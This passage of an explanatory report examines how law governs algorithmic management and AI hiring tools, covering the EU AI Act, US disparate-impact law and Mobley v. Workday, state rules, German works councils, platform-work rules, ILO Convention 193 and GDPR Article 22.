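The oversight rules mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An employer can also become a provider. If the insurer set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it might have to take on the provider's duties.

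Under the Act, providers of employment systems normally certify their own products, so no outside body has to examine them before sale. The Act therefore relies at first on the self-supervision that its supporters distrust, but public authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The EU has postponed these duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer that buys a tool shortly before the deadline could therefore use it for years without these safeguards. The Act already bans AI that infers workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

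Adams-Prassl objects that a product-safety law does not track how employers actually use a system and gives individuals no meaningful rights. Applicants can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation or a new decision. He proposes a right to accurate employment decisions and a yearly impact assessment by the employer. He also warns that some management software may fall outside the legal definition of AI. The program that compared Ana's parcel scans with a target might be an example, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

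### How US law treats a biased tool

The United States has no federal law specifically about AI in hiring, but its older discrimination laws apply to decisions that employers make with software. The main ones are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

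Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as telling software to reject everyone over 50. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. It does not require intent, which makes the concept important for software. Amazon's engineers, for example, did not intend to build a model that marked down women.

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 120 men (30%) and 84 women (21%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, which here is 21/30, or 0.7. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. With this many applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 300 times.

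The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it measures something related to the job and necessary for the business. The women can then answer that a less harmful method would have worked just as well. In age cases the employer has an easier defence, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

Title VII bars an employer from removing the gap by adding points to every woman's score or giving women a lower cut-off. The employer has to change what the tool measures instead, perhaps by dropping a criterion that has little to do with the work.

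On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on assessing AI hiring tools. But a president cannot repeal a statute, so workers, applicants and states can still sue.

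Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting an applicant's lawsuit against Workday. The immediate loss was therefore limited. The greater loss may be the cases the agency would have brought later, since a rejected applicant lacks its budget and investigative powers. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expected fewer federal cases and more from states and private plaintiffs.

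### Rules in the states

Since October 2025, civil-rights regulations in California have made it unlawful to use an automated decision system that discriminates against a protected group. An employer's defence depends partly on whether it tested for bias and on how good, recent and broad the tests were, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026).

Separate regulations from the state's privacy agency impose duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, mainly on larger businesses. If software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision on hiring, pay, work allocation or dismissal, the business must notify people beforehand and explain the decision if they ask. In many cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. An employer avoids these duties if someone who understands the output reviews it along with other information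 and has the authority to change the decision. As with the federal principal-basis test, much depends on whether that review really happens. Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026) points out that a newer California law on automated decisions, SB 947, excludes job applicants, so they rely on these two sets of regulations.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers of any size from using AI that discriminates, intentionally or not, in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Employers must tell staff when they use AI for such decisions, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected trait. In Connecticut, employers have had to give notice since October 2026, and cannot defend a discrimination claim by saying that they relied on the tool. New York City has a law on bias audits.

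Colorado's position is less settled. In 2024 it passed a broader law that would require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, but legislators later postponed its start to June 2026. Legal 500 omits Colorado from its November 2026 list of states whose laws protect workers in this area, which suggests that applicants cannot rely on the original law.

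### Mobley's claim against Workday

The leading US case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages since 2017 and got none of them, although he met the requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) includes among his examples an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

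Mobley sued Workday in 2023, but not the employers. The court rejected his first complaint because he had not adequately explained why laws on employers should apply to a software company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He revised it, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part to proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation.

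Lin based her decision on the discrimination laws' definition of an employer, which includes "any agent" of the employer. Courts had already held outside firms liable when employers delegated traditional functions to them, including a firm that calculated staff pensions and paid women less. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is also a traditional function of employers, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program does it.

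She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and removes everyone over 40. The company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because its program does not take part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. Lin concluded that the law's reference to agents was meant to close this accountability gap.

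Lin dismissed three other parts of the case. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. She also found that Mobley had not shown intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending that effect. His claim that Workday had helped employers break California's discrimination law failed because he did not accuse any particular employer of discriminating, though Lin let him revise it. The disparate-impact claims survived, partly because so many different employers that used Workday had rejected Mobley.

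A record of 100 straight rejections is a reasonable ground for letting a case continue, but weak evidence that the tools discriminate. An applicant with a 5% chance of success each time has about a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row. If his chance of success is 2%, this rises to 13%. Workday is such a large vendor that many people could have such a record without any discrimination. The plaintiffs will need to compare how the tools treat different groups.

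### The nationwide collective

In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that people with a similar complaint can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet this last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the system either sent that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

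Workday objected that it does not make recommendations. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" could count as denying a recommendation, but told the two sides to work out the exact cutoff.

Workday also argued that employers can switch the AI features off and that applicants' qualifications vary too much for a joint case. Lin replied that the applicants all raise the same question, whether the AI puts older people at a disadvantage. The alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms, so people could join without first proving that they would have got the job. Their qualifications could still affect any compensation.

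Workday said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in this period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin rejected that scale as a reason not to notify them. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people whose applications went through HiredScore, according to the recruitment consultancy Integral Recruiting. More than 15,000 people have joined, Boursorama reports.

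### The rulings of 2026

HR Dive reports that on 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law protects only existing employees from disparate impact. A ruling for Workday could have ended the collective's claim, because all its members were applicants. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In March, Lin had also dismissed some claims under California law but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them. On 22 June, she let the revised claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this could help applicants who live in other states. Under California law, Workday would also be directly responsible for its own part in hiring, whether or not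 the employer was liable.

The June ruling also revived a claim by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. She argues that hiring software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave and reject people for that reason. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

In a ruling partly in Workday's favour on 29 May, a magistrate judge let the company keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Dickinson Wright adds that the plaintiffs could not make Workday produce its customers' applicant data either, because its contracts gave it no right to demand that data from customers.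 The plaintiffs can still seek the underlying facts and try to get data from the employers, but there may be thousands of employers. A court's power to compel evidence is therefore less useful when the vendor tests through its lawyers and the employers hold the records.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent a much larger group, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Hoff (2026), in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November, arguing that the tools did not affect everyone in the same way. Workday also asked Lin to break up the age collective. She plans to hold a hearing in March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, and told The Spokesman-Review that its customers keep full control of hiring (*AI weeds out older and minority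 job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

### How vendor and employer share responsibility

On Lin's reading, responsibility depends on who performs the employer's function. If the insurer writes a rule that excludes applicants with a gap in their CV and the software only applies it, the insurer alone is responsible for the rule. If the vendor's model decides that gaps count against people, the vendor may be liable as the insurer's agent, but delegating the task does not release the insurer from responsibility. In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, an applicant is suing the employer instead of the vendor over a system that allegedly used postcodes, schools and work history as proxies for race.

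In most tools, the employer sets the requirements and the vendor's model scores how well each applicant meets them. One way to separate their effects would be to score the same applications again with neutral settings. If the gap between older and younger applicants fell from nine points to two, the employer's settings would account for most of it. If it stayed at nine, the vendor's model would be the more likely cause. Lin has left the question of how far employers' preferences explain any disparity to a later stage of the case.

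Discrimination law would not help everyone whom software treats wrongly. Ana lost her job because an update removed a code, which is not discrimination unless the error harms a protected group more than others. She might have a claim if the warehouse usually assigned workers with disabilities to the damaged-parcel bench. The AI Act gives each party duties in advance, an approach that could also cover such faults if her employer's software counts as AI.

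### Cost, delay and conflicting rules

Opponents of supervision by courts can point out that by the March 2027 hearing, *Mobley* will have lasted about four years without a ruling on whether the tools discriminate. A vendor can replace its model several times in that period. Supporters reply that the risk of a lawsuit changes behaviour long before a judgment, and Fisher Phillips is already warning employers that their vendors' tools may expose them to claims. But it is unclear whether such warnings make the tools fairer. After the May ruling, a company might respond by having its lawyers run the bias tests so that nobody else can see the results.

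Cost is a problem for applicants as well as companies. Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the plaintiffs argue individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because of their expense and complexity. If, for example, the statistical analysis cost $500,000 and each applicant could win $5,000, nobody would sue alone, but 15,000 people could share the cost for about $33 each. Workday's request to break up the collective matters because granting it would prevent applicants from sharing the cost this way.

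Compliance costs fall most heavily on small firms that hire few people. Regulators could reduce these costs by requiring vendors to do the testing. A €200,000 test shared equally among 500 customers would cost each €400, though it would not reveal problems caused by one customer's settings.

Some claims may also be easier to prove. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that an applicant's score is a kind of consumer report, like a credit report. If they are right, applicants would have the right to be told about the score and to dispute it, without having to prove that the model is biased.

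The objection about conflicting rules is only partly convincing. An employer that hires in several states has to follow different laws on notice, testing and permitted data, but these laws mostly add requirements rather than contradict each other. An employer that notifies everyone, tests its tools and avoids using postcodes will meet many of the requirements at once. At a hearing in June, Lin suggested that Workday's argument against applying California law would expose the company to "the laws of all 50 states", Law360 reports. Applying the law of the vendor's home state could give the vendor one main set of rules, although employers would still have to follow the law wherever they hire.

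The conflict between the federal government and the states is harder to resolve. The Justice Department has gone to court to block a state AI law, but according to Dickinson Wright, federal law had not displaced any state's rules by November 2026. A single national law would be simpler for companies, but if it replaced the state rules while federal agencies still refused to enforce disparate impact rules, applicants would have to bring nearly all such cases themselves.

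## The case for supervision by workers and their representatives

Neither discrimination law nor the regulator was likely to help Ana, the warehouse worker dismissed over a missing code. But the people who worked at the damaged-parcel bench could have noticed the fault within days, because their scores would have dropped sharply while they worked as hard as before.

Unions and labour lawyers who want workers to supervise these systems start from this advantage. Suppose three people from different teams work at the bench in the same month. Each manager sees one red score and may conclude that the worker is slow. A union representative who hears from all three can ask what they have in common. Workers also lose pay or jobs when the software is wrong, so they have a stronger reason than the employer to look for errors.

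Workers mostly look for errors that hurt them. If the software wrongly flags four people as slow and overlooks four who are slow, the representative will hear only from the first four. Workers also have to know that the software exists to spot its errors. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports a survey of about 1,400 European workers, mostly in telecoms and information technology, in which 34% did not know whether their workplace used such tools. Rejected applicants are in an even weaker position because they usually have no representative at the company.

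### Why data protection does not cover workload

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what employers may do with personal data. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Suppose a warehouse tells its staff which scans it records, deletes them after three months and lets each worker see her own. It then raises the target from 180 parcels an hour to 220, which cuts the time for each parcel from 20 seconds to about 16. The work becomes much harder, even though the data are as accurate and well protected as before.

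AI can also add work that a target leaves out. An employer may expect more output because a tool is supposed to save time, even if staff spend much of that time correcting the tool's mistakes.

*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, points out that EU safety law requires employers to protect workers' health in every aspect of their work. But this duty rests on general principles of prevention, so somebody still has to decide whether 16 seconds a parcel is too fast. Supporters of supervision by workers want the people who handle the parcels to have a say in that decision.

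### What each right lets workers change

Workers' rights over a new system range from hearing about it to negotiating its terms. National laws differ in the details, but the main forms work like this:

| Right | What the employer must do | What workers can stop or change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell workers or their representatives about the system | Nothing directly, but they can use what they learn to complain or sue |
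| Consultation | Ask for their views and consider them before deciding | Only what the employer agrees to change |
| Co-determination | Get the representatives' agreement, or a ruling from a neutral body | They can hold up the system and change its terms |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiate a contract with a union | Whatever the union can win, possibly by striking; the contract is then usually enforceable |

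The value of each right depends on when workers can use it. Suppose the warehouse is about to sign a three-year software contract worth €300,000. If the staff ask now for a permanent marker for the damaged-parcel bench, the employer can make it a condition of the purchase, and the vendor could lose the contract by refusing. If they ask a month after signing, the vendor can charge extra or refuse. This is why Aloisi and De Stefano want bargaining to cover the introduction and design of a system.

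### German works councils

German law has some of the best-known co-determination rights. Employees in any workplace with at least five staff may elect a works council, which has a say in working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, from the American economics research organisation NBER.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts interpret "designed to" broadly, to cover any device that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends. Software that logs each worker's scans would normally count.

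If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee, which has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair. The committee can impose terms, so the council cannot block a system forever. But an employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a ruling risks a court order to stop.

Before each dismissal, the employer must also tell the council its reasons and hear the council's views. A dismissal without this hearing is void. The council usually cannot prevent a dismissal by objecting, but in Ana's case it could have asked why the software had applied the standard target to someone on the damaged-parcel bench. When it first approved the software, it could also have insisted that the employer report any later updates.

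These rights help only where employees have elected a council, and monitoring is only part of what such systems change. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) examines algorithmic management in German logistics. The system concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power, even though managers were not trying to build a surveillance regime. A council may struggle to resist this kind of change with a right that mainly covers monitoring.

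### A contract clause on tracking data

A union can also limit what an employer does with a system's output without controlling the system itself. The Teamsters union's 2018 national contract with the American parcel company UPS barred UPS from dismissing an employee based solely on information from GPS tracking or a successor system, unless the employee had been dishonest. The contract defined dishonesty as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. For any other offence that warranted dismissal, UPS had to confirm the violation by direct observation or other corroborating evidence.

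Under a similar clause on scan data, Ana would probably have kept her job, because her employer had no evidence against her except the scans. Nobody would have needed to understand the software or find the missing code. But the clause protects workers only at the last step. It does not stop an employer from using the same data to set a faster pace, and a manager who wants to dismiss someone can look for corroborating evidence.

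### An experiment in three German firms

There is little direct evidence on whether involving workers improves these systems. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the research team altered its design in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to adopt.

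They agreed on one that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better. This suggests that a system's most productive design need not be the worst for staff. In the warehouse, for example, exempting the damaged-parcel bench from the target would barely reduce productivity.

The opening summary of Aloisi and De Stefano's article presents the experiment as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. The experiment does not support so strong a claim, because the participants judged a simulation and the firms had not yet run the agreed design for a year. Germany is also a favourable place to test consultation because managers there are used to dealing with works councils. Milanez herself calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

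TUAC, the unions' advisory body at the OECD, points to evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management harms workers less where they have substantial influence over company decisions. This evidence comes from real workplaces, but employers who share decisions with their staff may also treat them better in other ways. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference is due to workers' influence over the software.

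### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU's most detailed rights for workers over algorithms so far apply to platform work, where an app assigns jobs such as deliveries and taxi rides. The chapter on algorithmic management in its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account. It also bans platforms from collecting data on workers' private conversations, tracking them off duty or predicting whether they will join a union.

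A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review of an important decision, the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must also assess the effects of its systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and change or stop a system if it finds a high risk of discrimination.

Platforms have to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing a system or substantially changing it. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. But the platform can still go ahead over the representatives' objections, so this right falls short of co-determination.

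A directive requires governments to pass laws that achieve set aims, and workers generally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country has passed such a law. The deadline for passing these laws was 2 December 2026. By late November, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Human Rights Watch puts the number of gig workers in the EU at 43 million. The Brussels Times reported that on the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

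Italy's version shows how a national law can give the rules some force. Under a draft decree the government approved in July, platforms would have to have people supervise their automated systems, assess the effects periodically and correct any problems. If a risk of discrimination emerges, platforms may have to stop using the system altogether, according to Mondaq's *Work Through Digital Platforms* (2026).

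The Commission can take governments that are late in writing a directive into national law to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in doing so with a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules, since employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them.

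### The ILO convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. In June 2026 its members adopted Convention No. 193, the first international labour standard specifically on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and fourteen governments abstained, including those of India, Japan and the United Kingdom.

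The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers both employees and self-employed workers. Its main articles on automated systems require governments to take the following measures:

| Article | What governments must do |
|---|---|
| 13 | Make platforms tell workers, before they start, and workers' representatives that automated systems monitor work, evaluate it or generate decisions about it, and how far this affects working conditions or access to work |
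| 14 | Ensure "responsible use" of automated systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work |
| 15 | Give workers, on request, a written explanation of significant harmful decisions, and a review "as appropriate" if the platform withholds money, suspends an account or ends the work; ensure "appropriate human involvement" |
| 16 | Safeguard workers' personal data and let them ask to see, correct or erase it |
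| 17 | Prohibit suspensions, deactivations and terminations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds |

The effect of the ILO's platform economy convention depends largely on how governments interpret words such as "appropriate". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a review under Article 15 must involve a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. This seems right, because software that applied the same rule to the same data would produce the same decision. But a government could try to meet the requirement with a clerk who has little time for each case.

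De Stefano also thinks Article 14 obliges governments to promote collective bargaining over these systems. The article does not mention bargaining, but the fundamental rights it refers to include "the effective recognition of the right to collective bargaining". His reading is plausible, though a government could reply that it already respects this right by letting platform workers form unions. Employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated Articles 14, 15 and 17 behind closed doors, so few records exist to settle such disputes. De Stefano discloses that he advised the workers' side in the negotiations and drafted a convention for the international trade union confederation.

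By itself, Article 13 gives representatives only information, which is less than EU platforms will owe them. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform might cite this protection to keep the details of a ranking secret.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. A country that ratifies it must apply it to platforms operating on its territory, but may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if there are substantial special problems and it has consulted employers' and workers' organisations. An American company would have to follow the rules for its drivers there unless an exclusion applied, even though the US government voted against the convention.

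### The planned Quality Jobs Act

Neither the directive nor the convention covers conventional employers, such as Ana's warehouse or the insurance company to which Samir applied. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that workers under similar automated control can have different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform. The Quality Jobs Act, which the European Commission is preparing, could reduce this difference.

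The European Commission consulted unions and employers' organisations on the Quality Jobs Act from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) proposes making automated decisions in algorithmic management "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the rules under consideration would also guarantee human supervision. The law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would use one directive or several laws.

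The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called in January for EU legislation on algorithmic management, which Pape reports it wants based on a "human in control" principle. When the second consultation opened, ETUC said the proposals were not ambitious enough and objected that the Commission was still considering non-legislative options. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, has since said that guidance can be useful but "rules are how we make sure that these rights remain a reality", according to *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs* (2026), a statement from the centre-left S&D Group in the European Parliament.

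Employers are more cautious. BusinessEurope (2026) told the Commission that quality jobs result from competitiveness, and Pape reports that the group warns against excessive regulation and measures that could undermine negotiations between employers and unions. However, Otto reports in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie* that Robert Lisicki of the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan called the Commission's initial account of AI and algorithmic management balanced and was more worried about its plans for subcontracting.

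Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments before and during a system's use, ban the monitoring of union activity, guarantee independent human review and make employers suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining. The European Parliament's resolution of December 2025 asks that employers inform and consult workers, which would leave the final decision with the employer.

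Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December 2026, but no adoption had been reported by the time the platform deadline passed. After adoption, Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would take effect around the end of 2031.

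### Employers' objections and the replies

One objection is that talks with workers' representatives would cause delay. If a vendor updates its software every month and each update needs six weeks of talks, the employer would need 72 weeks of talks a year. An agreement can avoid this by requiring consent only for changes that affect targets, scores or penalties. Two such changes a year would need 12 weeks of talks. But nobody at Ana's warehouse knew that the update would affect scores, so the employer would also have to rerun a set of old cases after each update and tell the representatives if the results changed.

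Employers can also object that works councils and unions lack the expertise to judge complex software. This is often true, but managers may not understand the software either. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the use of AI, so the employer pays. An expert who costs €15,000 costs €15 per worker in a company of 1,000 but €500 per worker in a company of 30, so small firms may need help from a union or an expert they share with others. Workers can notice some important faults without technical expertise, because anyone who has worked at the damaged-parcel bench, for example, knows that those parcels take longer.

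Representatives may also put some workers' interests above others'. If most of the staff work on the fast lines, a works council could accept a higher target in exchange for a bonus and leave the few people at the bench worse off. A council that represents current staff may care little about how the hiring software treats applicants. Regular elections give workers some control over their representatives, but they do not help applicants, and a small minority can easily lose a vote.

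Employers' organisations such as BusinessEurope argue that existing law is enough, but each law leaves a gap. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, the AI Act does not cover all management software, and the GDPR does not limit workload. The employers' argument is more convincing in Germany, where a works council can already negotiate over monitoring software, than in countries without such rights. BDA, the German employers' confederation, prefers collective agreements to more EU legislation, but a worker without a union or a works council may have no agreement. A new EU right to consultation would not help her much either unless she and her colleagues first had a representative.

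## The case for reserving some decisions for people

A works council can bargain over the target at Ana's warehouse, but it could also agree to let the software dismiss anyone who misses it. Some lawyers and philosophers think no agreement should allow this. They think a person should decide whether someone loses her job, however accurate the software becomes.

### A claim that better software would not answer

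This view is stronger than the claim that automation still makes too many mistakes. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* describes the dismissal of Diallo, whose previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then carried out the dismissal, which his managers could neither explain nor overrule. The article blames an old-fashioned, poorly designed system and suggests that real AI could have saved him.

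If poor design is the only problem, the case for a human decision gets weaker as the software improves. Suppose that software dismisses 1,000 people and only one of them wrongly. Someone who objects only to poor design might accept this if managers would make more mistakes. The stronger view is that a person should make these decisions however accurate the software is, so someone who holds it would object to all 1,000 dismissals.

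### Reasons, excuses and mercy

On the stronger view, an employer owes a dismissed worker reasons from someone who can answer for them. Software can print "sustained low productivity" on a letter, but it bears no responsibility for being wrong. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a 1979 IBM slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The conclusion does not quite follow, because a court can hold the employer accountable for its software. But a company can pay compensation even if nobody there can justify the decision, as Diallo's managers could not.

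A manager can also consider an excuse that nobody anticipated. Suppose Samir misses his targets at the insurance company for a month because his father is dying. The software's designers could add a field for family illness, but the next person may have a different excuse, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from previous ones. Managers generalise from past cases too, but they can stop when someone gives them a reason.

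Mercy means treating someone more leniently than the rules provide, even if they have no good excuse. An employer could program the software to forgive every first offence, but that would just be a milder rule, because nobody would have considered the particular worker and decided to spare them.

Some philosophers add that such a decision should weigh on whoever makes it, and that a manager who leaves it to software avoids a responsibility that comes with the job. Adams-Prassl and four colleagues argued in a 2023 article that flexibility and empathy depend on human agency, and that management without it can violate workers' dignity.

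*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports a lab study in which participants thought aloud about automated decisions. Many found the decisions undignified or strange, and one complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". This is weak support for reserving some decisions for people, since people may get used to automated ones.

### Which decisions to reserve

People who support reserving decisions for humans disagree about how widely to do so. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) doubts that one general ban can work for fields as different as consumer finance, healthcare and employment. He suggests banning the automation of specific decisions, such as dismissal, and using other safeguards elsewhere.

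In their 2023 article, Adams-Prassl and his colleagues chose dismissal as the decision to reserve for people because it is uniquely harmful and because the law already has to identify when an employer decided on it, for example to calculate notice. A rule limited to dismissals is also easier to follow. In a warehouse where 1,000 workers each do 20 shifts a month, spending one minute on each of the 20,000 shift assignments would take 333 hours. If the warehouse dismisses five people a month, a manager could spend three hours on each case and need only 15 hours. If a rule required a person to approve every shift assignment, Adams-Prassl and his colleagues would expect managers to approve most of them without checking.

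Some governments reserve more decisions for people than just dismissals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites a Canadian directive that requires a person to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.

A rule that covers only dismissal is easy to evade, since an employer could let scheduling software cut an employee's hours until she leaves. It also doesn't protect job applicants. The stronger view is harder to apply to applicants because an employer has no existing relationship with most of the people it rejects, and so arguably owes them less than it owes someone who has worked there for years.

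### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's general rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects, and the regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the worker give her view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The employer would probably find it hard to show that automating a dismissal was necessary, but Adams-Prassl and his colleagues think the exceptions leave enough doubt that an explicit ban is needed.

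Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities says a decision still counts as "solely" automated if someone routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. Under the guidance, an employer can't escape the rule by having someone click "confirm". For a decision to fall outside the rule, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

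In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the lender could say the decision was its own, and the agency, which understood the score, would owe the applicant no explanation.

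The ruling could have a similar effect in hiring. If the insurer nearly always rejects applicants whom a vendor's tool grades D, the vendor may be making automated decisions under Article 22. But the court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on the tool's output for the rule to apply, and Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment added to the confusion about the rule. It is also less clear how the ruling applies to an employer that runs the software itself, because the case involved two separate companies. In his June 2026 policy paper, Adams-Prassl interprets the ruling broadly, as covering a human in the loop who draws strongly on an automated output.

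### The British change

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021, a government taskforce recommended removing the right, which raised fears of automated dismissals, according to the UK Labour Law Blog (2021). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed most of that right. Employers can now generally make solely automated decisions if they tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In the Oxford Law Faculty's *The algorithmic boss*, Adams-Prassl says that from January 2026 the country no longer has "a general right to a human decision".

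The British rule lets the software decide first and gives the worker a human review afterwards. So Ana could lose her job before anyone heard her explanation, and the manager reviewing her case would have to justify reversing a decision that had already taken effect.

### California's SB 947

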